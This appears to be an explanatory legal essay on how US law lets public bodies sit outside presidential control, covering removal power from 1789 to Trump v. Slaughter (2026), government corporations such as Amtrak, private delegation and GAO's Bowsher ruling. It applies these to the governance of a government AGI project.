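# Placing Public Bodies Outside Executive Control: Legislative, Quasi-Private, Contractor and Treaty Forms

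## What does it mean to put a public body outside executive control?

A public body is outside executive control when the head of the government cannot decide alone what the body does. Central banks and national audit offices are examples. Legislatures set up such bodies to make decisions that they do not want to depend on who won the last election, such as the level of interest rates. They also set them up to do work that would be worthless if the people under review could influence it, such as auditing a ministry's accounts. Independence is a matter of degree, and a body may be free to publish what it likes but still depend on the government for its money and its building.

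In the United States, the answer depends on how the Constitution divides the federal government into three branches. Congress makes the laws and approves spending, the President heads the executive branch, which carries out the laws, and the courts decide cases. Senior federal officials are "officers of the United States", meaning people in continuing posts with significant legal authority. The Constitution requires the President to nominate them and the Senate to confirm them. For lesser ("inferior") officers, Congress may give the power of appointment to the President alone, to a court or to the head of a department. The only method of dismissal the Constitution sets out is impeachment, in which the House of Representatives accuses an official and the Senate tries the case.

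Lawyers call the President's power to dismiss federal officials the removal power, and they have argued since the founding over whether Congress may limit it. The usual limit is for-cause protection, a law that lets the President dismiss an official only for stated reasons. Under the standard version, which covered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the regulator of unfair business practices, the President could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and not over a disagreement about policy. Under other rules Congress added, the five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress wanted policy to hold steady through a change of President, and FTC cases against companies to be decided without regard to their standing with the White House.

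### The removal power from 1789 to 2020

Both sides in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruling that removed the legal basis for most of this protection, argue from events in 1789. The First Congress was creating the first departments, and a draft bill said that the head of foreign affairs was "to be removable by the President". Some members thought the Senate had to agree to any dismissal. Others thought Congress could settle the matter as it liked. James Madison and his allies held that the Constitution had already given the power to the President. They persuaded the House to strike the clause, because it suggested that Congress was granting the power, and to insert one that assumed the President already had it. The new clause specified who would keep the department's papers whenever the President removed its head. This episode became known as the Decision of 1789.

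After the Civil War, Congress tried to take a share of the power to remove officers. The Tenure of Office Act of 1867 required the Senate's consent before a President could fire most officers, and an 1876 law did the same for postmasters. Congress repealed the 1867 act in 1887, but the 1876 law was still in force when Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate. Myers sued for back pay and lost. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, wrote that because the President must see the laws carried out, he has to be able to remove people he can no longer answer for.

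By then Congress had found a different device. When it set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railways, it allowed commissioners to be dismissed only for cause and kept no role for itself in dismissing them. The Federal Reserve Board followed in 1913 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, a combative conservative who stood in the way of the New Deal, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) classified the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" because it filled in the details of Congress's general standards and heard cases. The Court held that the FTC therefore had no part of the executive power,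 so Congress could protect its members from dismissal without cause. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on the same plan.

The Court later lost confidence in the classification. In 1988 it conceded that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 it rejected a scheme with two layers of protection from removal. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) then struck down for-cause protection for an agency with a single director. That ruling made dismissal at will the general rule and left *Humphrey's* standing as an exception for expert commissions, although the Court no longer accepted the reasoning behind it.

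### What the Court decided in *Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not allege neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. It held that the FTC's for-cause protection violates the separation of powers and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*.

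Chief Justice John Roberts based his argument on the idea of a single accountable President. The framers knew of executives that shared power with a council and rejected that arrangement, in part because council members can shift blame to one another. A single President cannot carry out every law in person, so officers help, and the power they use is the President's. If such an officer could defy the President and keep the job, voters would be holding the President responsible for acts the President could not stop. Roberts concluded that the power to dismiss these officers at will is part of the executive power itself, and that Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit the power to pardon. He found that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court, and he did not think the question close. *The executive branch needs an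 executive* (Rogers, 2026), an opinion piece, gives the popular version of the argument, which is that voters can vote out a president but not a commissioner.

Roberts also denied that independence had ever kept these agencies out of politics. He argued that shielding an agency from the President tends to increase Congress's influence over it, a point he took from a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now on the Court and joined the dissent.

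Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that having a single President does not imply an unlimited presidential power to fire officials. Alexander Hamilton also wanted a single executive, yet he wrote during the ratification debates that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". Parliament had often restricted the English Crown's power to remove officials, and Sotomayor found no sign that the framers meant a President to have more power than a king. In 1790 Congress put the Chief Justice and the Vice President on the commission that managed the national debt, and no President could fire either of them. Roberts replied that a President could still have removed them from the commission. Sotomayor added that accountability to the President is one constitutional value among several, and that elected politicians should weigh it against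 continuity and impartial administration.

The dissent gives the better account of what the House voted on in 1789. Members disagreed about whether the Senate had a part in dismissals, and no version of the bill dealt with whether Congress could limit the grounds for them. Saikrishna Prakash, a legal scholar whose later work the majority cites in support, reached the same conclusion in 2006. Roberts answers that a power that comes from the Constitution is, by its nature, one Congress cannot limit. That is a reasonable argument about what the vote implied, but it does not show that the House settled the question. Anyone designing a public body today must still work with the majority's rule.

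How far the rule reaches is less certain than the headlines suggested. ABC News' *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026) described the Court as striking down protections at more than two dozen agencies. Strictly, the justices decided only the FTC's case. Their reasoning, though, extends to any commission that regulates private parties, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, puts similar provisions elsewhere on "precarious legal footing". Sotomayor's list of agencies at risk includes:

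- the Nuclear Regulatory Commission;
- the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas;
- the Consumer Product Safety Commission;
- the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents;
- the Merit Systems Protection Board, which guards the civil service against political abuse.

Lawyers disagree about how exposed these bodies already are. In *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) quote Joel Eisen of the University of Richmond, who thinks no legal doctrine now stops a President from removing a FERC commissioner. Ari Peskoe of Harvard pointed out that the Supreme Court's ruling does not explicitly end FERC's protection, and that the matter stays open until a President fires a commissioner and the commissioner sues. A month later, Farah (2026) reported in *Supreme Court tees up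 new test of FERC's political independence* that such a test was coming.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in *Trump v. Cook* on the same day. It left open the position of specialist courts such as the Tax Court and of bodies that hold no executive power, and it did not address inferior officers. According to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (August 2026), a federal appeals court was to hear a dispute that autumn over the firing of two immigration judges, which could affect the wider federal workforce.

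### The means of control

If Slaughter had won, the President would still have had plenty of influence over the FTC. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, and Justice Sotomayor, who dissented, both observe that Presidents have many other ways to steer an agency. In general, an official has seven means of controlling a public body.

- Appointing. On the first day of his second term Trump named a new FTC chair; the old one resigned her seat a few weeks later, as custom has it, and he could nominate a successor without firing anybody.
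- Dismissing. Slaughter and Bedoya lost their posts on the President's word.
- Directing. A 2025 executive order extended White House review of draft regulations to many independent agencies.
- Funding. The White House budget office can press an agency to change its policies while it draws up the agency's budget.
- Contracting. The University of California ran the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory alone from 1943 until 2006, when the Department of Energy gave the contract to a new company that the university had to share with Bechtel and other firms.
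- Granting security clearances. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission ended J. Robert Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser by withdrawing his access to secrets.
- Holding the site and equipment. In March 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, got into the headquarters of the US Institute of Peace with police help, over the objections of the institute's leaders.

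For-cause protection blocks dismissal but none of the other six. A clause that protects commissioners from dismissal doesn't cover their staff. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that moved tens of thousands more federal positions, some of them in independent agencies, into a category without the ordinary civil-service safeguards. A director who has a secure job but no budget, and whose staff the President can replace, is only weakly independent.

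Congress may still be able to limit the President's control of a commission whose members have lost for-cause protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could forbid a commission to act without a minimum number of members, which would let the Senate stall it by refusing to confirm nominees. Congress could also require a supermajority, so that the President's party would need at least one vote from the other side. Both ideas would slow an agency down, perhaps to a halt. After *Slaughter*, the supermajority would also have to be based on the total number of seats, filled or vacant, or a President could avoid the requirement by firing the minority. By June 2026 the FTC was down to two commissioners.

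### Seven other forms, and why AGI raises the question

Governments have other ways of keeping a body at a distance from the executive, most of which are older than the for-cause commission or developed alongside it. A legislative-branch agency, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, belongs to the same branch as Congress. A trust, such as the Smithsonian Institution, holds money and collections for a stated purpose under a governing board. The twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks are member-owned, with their stock held by commercial banks in each district. A nonprofit regulator, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies, is legally a private corporation. The trust, the member-owned bank and the nonprofit regulator are all quasi-private bodies, which combine a public function with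 private ownership, membership or corporate form. In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns and funds the site, and a university, company or nonprofit runs it under contract. Countries with a Westminster system have officers of parliament, watchdogs such as the auditor-general who answer to parliament and not to ministers. A treaty organisation, such as the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, is created by agreement between states and has its own legal personality and governing council.

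The choice among these forms matters in a new way for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A government that owned, directed or mainly funded a project to build AGI could give unusual power to whoever commanded the project. An official who wants to misuse an ordinary agency needs many employees to cooperate, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. AGI could do much of those employees' work. Unless its developers had built in a way for it to refuse, it would do that work for anyone who had the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and enough computers to run them. Job security for the project's director would therefore be a weak safeguard, since an official could leave the director in place and take the machines. A court can reinstate a dismissed director, but it has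 no comparable remedy once somebody has copied the weights.

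## Which powers may a body hold if the President does not control it?

Congress can still create a body outside the President's control if the body holds no executive power. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court left that much of *Humphrey's* in place. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". He also cited a 1989 opinion in which Justice Antonin Scalia saw no strict constitutional obstacle to a "branchless" agency if the agency had no governmental power at all.

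A charter from Congress does not make a body part of the government. Georgetown University, the Boy Scouts of America and the Society of American Florists and Ornamental Horticulturalists all have one, but Roberts would probably not have expected any of them to hold state power. The President has no right to dismiss Georgetown's trustees. Most public bodies, however, are neither universities nor research offices for Congress, so whether they can operate outside the President's control depends on what counts as executive power.

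### Where executive power begins

Roberts gave one working test, drawing on two older cases: an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties.

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned the Federal Election Commission, which Congress created after Watergate to police campaign money. Congressional leaders chose four of its six voting members and the President chose two. The Court held that people chosen by Congress could gather and publish information, because Congress might have given that work to one of its own committees. But they could not sue those who broke the law. The Court reasoned that a lawsuit is "the ultimate remedy for a breach of the law", and the Constitution makes the President responsible for seeing the laws carried out. Congress responded by giving the President all six appointments, subject to the Senate's consent. *Buckley*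 was about who may choose officials, and *Slaughter* uses the same distinction between powers to settle who may dismiss them.

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) arose after the House of Representatives overruled the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country. The immigration statute let either chamber do this by its own vote. The Court struck down this power, known as a legislative veto. It added in a footnote that officials who fill in the details of a statute may look like lawmakers but are using executive power, because they act on authority Congress delegated to them. Roberts relied on that footnote to reject the "quasi-legislative" label from *Humphrey's*.

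Under *Chadha*, a body that writes binding rules for outsiders holds executive power, however technical the rules are. Congress also cannot keep control of the body by reserving a veto over those rules. Congress had written nearly 300 legislative vetoes into law over fifty years, but the Court said that their popularity made it examine them more closely.

### Sorting the FTC's work

The FTC administers about 80 statutes, and its tasks fall on both sides of the line.

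| Task | Example | Executive power? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing binding rules | Deciding when a website needs a parent's consent to collect a child's data | Yes |
| Deciding cases in-house | Ordering a company to comply, on pain of penalties, before the case reaches a court | Yes |
| Suing in federal court | Winning a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025 | Yes |
| Investigating a company | Demanding records to see whether it has broken the law | Probably, when the aim is enforcement |
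| Studying an industry for Congress | Writing a report that Congress has asked for | No |
| Advising a court | Recommending remedies in an antitrust case at the judge's request | Probably not |

The Court itself gave the first three answers. The others follow from *Buckley* and from what survives of *Humphrey's*. Investigation is the hardest power to classify, because the FTC could demand the same records from the same company for a report to Congress or for a lawsuit, and *Buckley* treats investigation as legislative only where it helps Congress to legislate. The majority in *Slaughter* mentioned the FTC's investigations together with its enforcement work and did not analyse them separately.

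Congress could probably protect FTC commissioners from dismissal again if it limited the commission to studying industries and advising courts. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could also divide an agency's powers among separate bodies. An independent body could then do the research while an agency under the President wrote the rules and brought the lawsuits. The independent body could embarrass the agency by publishing its findings, but could not force it to act.

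### When a corporation counts as part of the government

A legislature that wants more than a research bureau might try putting the work in a corporation and declaring it private. Congress did this with Amtrak, which it created in 1970 to keep passenger trains from disappearing. Under the founding statute, Amtrak would not be an agency of the United States government.

The first test of that clause came from an artist, Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays on public issues. Amtrak refused to show one of them in New York's Penn Station because it was political, and Lebron sued for breach of his right to free speech. Amtrak replied that it was not the government. Justice Scalia (1995), in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, rejected that defence for eight of the nine justices. He held that a corporation is part of the government, for the purposes of the First Amendment,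 if three things are true:

- the government created it by a special law;
- it exists to further governmental objectives;
- the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

The clause in Amtrak's statute still had some effect, because Congress can exempt a corporation from ordinary statutes, such as the one that governs how agencies make rules, and can take away its immunity from lawsuits. But Congress cannot exempt the corporation from the Constitution. Scalia reasoned that the government could otherwise escape its most serious obligations just by setting up a company.

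The later Amtrak cases were about power over other companies. Amtrak runs mostly on track owned by freight railways, where its trains have had legal priority since 1973. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), part of the Department of Transportation, to write joint performance standards. The 2010 standards required Amtrak's trains to be on time 80 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the route and year. They also limited the delays for which a freight railway was responsible to 900 minutes per 10,000 train-miles, and Amtrak's own conductors decided who was responsible. If the trains missed the standards for two quarters in a row, the Surface Transportation Board, a federal regulator, could investigate and make a freight railway pay damages to Amtrak.

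The freight railways sued, and in 2013 an appeals court accepted the statute's description of Amtrak as private and ruled that a private company could not help regulate its industry. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to set that decision aside. The Court held that Amtrak was part of the government because "the practical reality of federal control and supervision" outweighed the wording of the statute. The Secretary of Transportation held most of Amtrak's stock and sat on its nine-member board. The President appointed seven other directors and, in the executive branch's view, could dismiss them at will. Amtrak had received more than $41 billion in federal subsidies over 43 years, and Congress had required it to keep a route between Louisiana and Florida.

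A designer could keep a body outside Scalia's test by giving the government only a minority of the board seats. It is unclear how much that would help if the government also fully funded the body and set its mission, because presidential appointees held a majority of the seats on Amtrak's board in both cases.

A corporation can also be separate from the government for one legal purpose and part of it for another. In March 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously that New Jersey's state-created transit company is not an arm of the state and does not share its immunity from lawsuits, according to SCOTUSblog's case summary, *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation*. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corp*, the main reasons were that the company is a separate legal entity and that the state is not formally liable for its debts. The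 state's control over the company did not change the result. *Galette* concerned state immunity, so it does not weaken the Amtrak rulings, where control was central.

### Who has to be an officer

Once Amtrak counted as part of the government, the people using its power had to meet the constitutional rules for officers. Justice Samuel Alito set out those rules in a separate opinion in the 2015 case. Under *Buckley*, an officer is someone who exercises significant legal authority. Under *Edmond v. United States* (1997), an inferior officer works under the direction and supervision of someone the President appointed with the Senate's consent. An officer with no supervisor must be a principal officer, whom only the President can appoint. Officers also swear an oath to the Constitution and receive a commission from the President. The railways said that Amtrak's directors took no such oath, and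 the government did not respond.

The 2008 law failed this test because of its arbitration provision. If Amtrak and the FRA could not agree on the standards, either could ask the Surface Transportation Board to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision would be binding. An arbitrator whose decision is final has no supervisor and is therefore a principal officer, whom the Board had no right to appoint. The appeals court struck the arrangement down in 2016. Courts may judge a body even by powers it has never used. Nobody had ever called in an arbitrator, but Alito thought that made no difference, because the threat of arbitration was meant to push the two sides to compromise.

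*Slaughter* does not address inferior officers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that older decisions let Congress restrict the dismissal of some of them. Under these definitions, however, the head of a truly independent agency with significant legal authority cannot be an inferior officer, and so cannot be protected by those decisions. An inferior officer has a supervisor by definition, and after *Slaughter* the President can usually dismiss the supervisor.

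The government also argued that Amtrak was not regulating anybody and was only helping to measure its own performance. Alito disagreed, because a freight railway that met the standards ran less risk of having to pay damages and so had a strong incentive to obey them. "That is regulatory power," he wrote, and the appeals court later quoted him with approval. Their reasoning leaves less room for bodies that only gather and publish information. Such a body may still issue reports that readers are free to ignore, but if a statute made a failed safety test the trigger for an investigation and possible damages, the people who set the test would probably be regulating.

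### Giving public power to private bodies

A body that really is private faces a different limit. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one part of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on terms with more than half of the miners, every other producer had to comply or lose its customers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would regulate. In the Amtrak litigation, even the federal government accepted that Congress cannot delegate regulatory authority to a private entity.

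Judge Janice Rogers Brown (2016), in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, read *Carter Coal* as mainly a rule against self-interest. Her court was hearing the Amtrak case for the second time, this time treating Amtrak as part of the government, and it still ruled for the freight railways. Amtrak was required by statute to maximise its revenue and competed with the freight railways for scarce track. Brown held that the Constitution's due process guarantee forbids Congress to give a self-interested body power over its competitors, even if the body is public. The government objected that the FRA also had to agree to the standards. Brown answered that the FRA could not overrule Amtrak, because a dispute would go to the arbitrator, who might side with Amtrak.

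Brown wrote for an appeals court, and the Supreme Court has not adopted her reading. If her reading holds, Congress could not set up a profit-seeking AGI company and let it license its rivals. She declined to decide whether a government corporation can regulate at all when the President appoints only some of its directors, a question that will matter to anyone who proposes such a board.

According to Justia's *Association of American Railroads v. DOT* (2018), a case summary, the appeals court's remedy was to remove the arbitration clause and leave the rest of the scheme alone. Without an arbitrator, no standards could take effect without the permission of the FRA, a neutral federal agency, so Amtrak could not impose its preferred standards on the freight railways by itself.

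An agency's approval can also make it lawful for a private body to help with regulation. After *Carter Coal*, Congress passed a new coal law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which an agency could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court found this "unquestionably valid".

The Supreme Court considered the modern version of the arrangement in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, manages the fund and estimates the fund's costs each quarter. The FCC uses the estimate to set the charge, which was 25.2 percent of a company's projected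 revenue for the first quarter of 2022. The challengers argued that the nonprofit was in effect setting the charge itself.

Six justices upheld the scheme. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion stressed the FCC's control over the nonprofit. The FCC appoints its directors, approves its budget, forbids it to make policy and will review any complaint about its actions afresh. The nonprofit must submit its cost estimates at least 60 days before each quarter begins, so that the FCC has time to revise them, and the FCC can still change the charge for 14 days after publishing it. The challengers said that in practice the FCC approved whatever it received. Kagan replied that how often the FCC changed the figures was legally irrelevant, as long as they could not take effect without its consent. She added that a low rate of changes is hard to interpret because the two organisations discuss the figures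 informally beforehand.

Under this rule, a private body can have considerable practical influence, since an agency may lawfully defer to the body's experts for years. But that influence lasts only as long as the agency's leaders want it to, and the President can now dismiss the leaders of nearly any regulatory agency.

### The price of independence

The more power a body has over outsiders, the more control over it the Constitution gives the President. A body that studies an industry can be independent, but nobody has to follow its advice. If Congress lets the body make rules or bring lawsuits, the President can dismiss its leaders. Moving the work to a corporation does not help much, because a corporation that is part of the government is subject to the same rules, and a private one needs the approval of an agency that answers to the President.

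In his concurring opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch wrote that Congress may have given the regulatory commissions such broad powers only because it believed their members would be independent, and that those powers now belong in effect to the President. He warned that a President could also combine them. A business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face a hostile new rule from another. Congress could take the powers back, but according to the Congressional Research Service, Gorsuch warned that a President would probably veto the attempt. Creating a modest advisory body is likely to be easier than weakening a strong agency, because a President loses less by signing the bill.

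### What the Court left undefined

The boundary of executive power is still uncertain. Roberts thought the FTC was so clearly executive that the Supreme Court did not need to define the term's limits. Besides the historical exception for the Federal Reserve, he left two large areas unsettled.

One unsettled question is whether Congress may protect judges from dismissal if their courts are outside Article III, the part of the Constitution that gives federal judges their posts for life. These courts include the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, whose judges serve fixed terms. Roberts said that their protection raised different questions, which nobody had argued in the case. Justice Sotomayor asked what the difference could be, since the majority held that an agency uses executive power when it decides a case. Roberts did say firmly that Congress may protect judges of the District of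 Columbia and the territories, because they exercise the judicial power of those places and not the President's power.

Other tribunals have less precedent to rely on. *Wiener v. United States* (1958) protected members of the War Claims Commission from dismissal. The Commission only decided compensation claims from people imprisoned or interned in the Second World War, but *Wiener* rested on *Humphrey's*. Dismissed members of the Merit Systems Protection Board and of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, argued in *Slaughter* that their boards differ from the FTC because they mainly decide cases, but the Court did not say whether that difference is enough to protect their members.

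The other unsettled area is government work that imposes nothing on private parties. Under Roberts's test, an agency that acts against private parties has executive power, but it does not follow that an agency that leaves them alone has none. Frank Myers ran a post office, and the department head whose dismissal the First Congress debated in 1789 was to handle foreign affairs. Neither job involved regulating businesses, and Slaughter herself conceded that a postmaster's functions were purely executive. Running a laboratory or building a computer system with public money may be executive in the same sense, since both can carry out Congress's instructions without giving orders to outsiders. A government AGI project that regulated nobody would fall into this area, so its directors could not assume they were protected from dismissal by the President.

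## What can an agency of Congress do?

Congress has its own agencies, which the President does not run. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills will cost, the Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks how the executive branch spends public money. Under *Buckley*, bodies like these may inform Congress but may not enforce the law. Congress has twice tried to give one of its own bodies the final say over other people's decisions, and the Supreme Court struck down both attempts.

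Congress created GAO in 1921, as the General Accounting Office, because it wanted its own official to check that departments spent money as the law required. The office took over the staff, records and furniture of the Comptroller of the Treasury, an executive official. Its first head, J. R. McCarl, soon clashed with the executive branch. In 1923 he refused to follow the Attorney General's reading of a pay statute and declared that only Congress could hear appeals from his decisions.

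### Why the Comptroller General is hard to dismiss

The Comptroller General heads GAO and serves a single 15-year term. According to GAO's page *U.S. Comptroller General*, Congress forms a commission when the post becomes vacant. Its ten members are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the senior member from each party on each chamber's main oversight committee. The commission recommends at least three people to the President, who may ask for more names. The President then nominates someone from the list, and the Senate decides whether to confirm them.

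The Comptroller General's term is longer than any President's time in office. It cannot be renewed, so no one can offer reappointment in exchange for a favorable audit.

Congress can impeach the Comptroller General, as it can other officers. *31 U.S.C. § 703* also allows Congress to remove a Comptroller General by joint resolution, after notice and a chance for a hearing, but only for permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude.

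A joint resolution to remove the Comptroller General must pass both chambers, and the President may veto it. If the President supports removal, the resolution needs a simple majority in each chamber. If the President vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override, which is harder than impeachment, where the House needs only a simple majority and the Senate needs two-thirds. The protection is weakest when the President's party controls both chambers, because ordinary majorities and a plausible charge of inefficiency might then be enough.

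A 1920 bill would have let Congress remove the Comptroller General by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. Woodrow Wilson vetoed it because he thought Congress could not constitutionally take that power for itself, and the 1921 law used a joint resolution instead. Justice Byron White recounted this history in his dissent in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court's main ruling on what an agency of Congress may do. Six people had held the office by then, and Congress had never threatened to remove any of them.

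### A budget the President could not change

*Bowsher* arose from an attempt to make Congress and the President reduce the federal deficit. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, set a maximum deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991, falling to zero in the last year. If the deficit was going to exceed the limit by more than a set margin, automatic cuts would follow:

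1. The directors of the CBO and the White House budget office each estimated the coming year's deficit.
2. They calculated the necessary cuts program by program, half from defense and half from other spending, and sent a joint report to the Comptroller General.
3. The Comptroller General gave "due regard" to their figures, reached an independent judgment, explained any differences and reported to the President.
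4. The President had to order exactly those cuts, and could not "modify or recalculate" any of the figures.
5. Congress then had a limited time to find other savings by passing a law. If it did not, the cuts took effect.

The House thought the White House budget office was biased toward the President, so it wanted someone else to make the final decisions. Representative Richard Gephardt described the arrangement as "a wall" that kept the decisions away from both the President and Congress.

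Ronald Reagan signed the bill but objected that it gave the Comptroller General authority over the President. Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against it, sued within hours. A union of Treasury employees, whose members stood to lose cost-of-living increases, also sued. A three-judge court that included Antonin Scalia, not yet on the Supreme Court, ruled for them, and the Supreme Court agreed 7–2 in July 1986.

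Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five justices, argued that officials have reason to obey whoever can dismiss them. If Congress could dismiss the people who carry out a law, it could control how they did so, but *Chadha* had already held that Congress may do that only by passing new legislation. Burger concluded that Congress may remove an officer who executes the law only by impeachment.

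Burger then found that Congress had kept another way to remove the Comptroller General. "Inefficiency" and "neglect of duty" are broad terms, and Congress would interpret them. Since Congress could override a veto, he treated the clause as letting it act alone. He did not think it mattered that Congress had never used the power. A Comptroller General who wished to avoid dismissal would already have a reason to please Congress, which the lower court had called a "here-and-now subservience".

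The Court still had to decide whether the Comptroller General's work under the 1985 law was executive. The law's defenders said it was mechanical. Burger replied that the Comptroller General had to judge economic facts and interpret the statute to work out what to cut. He wrote that interpreting a law in order to carry it out was "the very essence" of executing it. He also stressed that the Comptroller General was in effect giving orders to the President.

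Burger's definition helps classify the work that *Slaughter* left unclassified because that work imposes nothing on private parties. The Comptroller General's figures bound the President, and the majority held that producing them was execution of the law, even though he was not regulating any company or bringing any lawsuit. People who ran a government AGI project would also have to interpret a statute and make decisions under it, so on this reasoning they would probably be using executive power.

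### Three other views of the case

The Court could have saved the budget process by striking out the removal clause, but Burger declined, partly because the 1985 law included a fallback. If a court rejected the Comptroller General's role, a joint committee would put the directors' figures to both chambers as a joint resolution, which would go to the President like any other.

In his *Bowsher v. Synar* dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun saw no sense in giving up a major budget law to preserve a 65-year-old removal power that Congress had never used. Both chambers had told the Court that they would rather lose the removal clause. Blackmun also thought the majority's approach made the outcome depend too much on who sued first. If the Comptroller General had challenged the removal clause 15 minutes before Synar sued, he argued, the lower court would presumably have struck down that clause and left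 the budget law alone.

Under Blackmun's proposed remedy in 1986, Congress could have removed the Comptroller General only by impeachment, and the President could not have dismissed the officer at will. After *Slaughter*, a Comptroller General who kept the budget-cutting power would probably come under the President's control.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, agreed with the result but not with Burger's reasons. He doubted that the label "executive" could settle the question, because the majority's view made the same budget figures executive if the Comptroller General produced them and legislative if Congress adopted them through the fallback. He also did not think the removal clause made the Comptroller General subservient to Congress, since he presumed that Congress would obey the limits it had written into the clause.

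Stevens emphasized that the Comptroller General worked for Congress. Four of the five statutory duties for investigating public money were expressly duties to Congress, and GAO could lend an employee to a congressional committee for up to a year. Congress can make policy that binds the nation only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. Stevens reasoned that Congress cannot avoid that procedure by giving the decision to its own agent, although it may delegate the same decision to an agency outside Congress. He rejected the idea that the budget work was clerical, and called it naive to think that "a mindless bank of computers" could safely do it.

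Under Burger's reasoning, Congress could fix such a law by giving up its power to remove the officer. Under Stevens's, that would not help as long as the officer's main job was to serve Congress. Later that month, in *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), GAO urged careful thought before anyone changed GAO's relationship with Congress and the President, and the removal clause is still in the statute.

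White's dissent gives the more convincing account of how the office worked in practice. He called the Comptroller General "one of the most independent officers in the entire federal establishment". Congress could already cut the Comptroller General's salary, staff and duties, or abolish the post, and nobody thought those powers disqualified the officer from executive work. The power to dismiss for cause, which was rarely available, added little to them. Burger had quoted members of Congress who expected "absolute control" over the Comptroller General's future, but White noted that they were discussing an earlier version of the bill, which allowed removal by concurrent resolution, with no role for the President.

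Burger answered that the separation of powers cannot depend on a judge's view of whether an officer is on good terms with Congress. His rule is easier to apply than White's, since a court only has to read the removal clause. But under his rule, decades of independent conduct do not help an agency if Congress has kept a power to dismiss its head.

### A veto over two airports

Congress soon tried another way of keeping control. The federal government owned National Airport, a few miles from the Capitol, and Dulles, farther out in Virginia. Both needed investment that the federal budget was unlikely to provide, so a 1986 law allowed the government to lease them to a regional authority that could raise money by selling bonds. Virginia and the District of Columbia had created the authority. Some members of the House feared that it would move flights from National to Dulles.

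To reassure them, Congress made the transfer conditional on a Board of Review made up of nine members of Congress. The board could veto the authority's budget, bond issues, regulations, master plan and choice of chief executive. If a court barred the board from operating, the authority would lose its power to make any of those decisions. Officially, the nine served "in their individual capacities" as representatives of the airports' users. In the House debate, one congressman praised the deal because "Congress retains its control without spending a dime".

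After the board did not veto a plan to expand National, people who lived under the flight paths sued. They won 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). Stevens, now writing for the majority, did not decide whether the veto was an executive or a legislative power, because it was unconstitutional in either case. An agent of Congress could not hold executive power, and Congress could exercise legislative power only by passing a bill and presenting it to the President.

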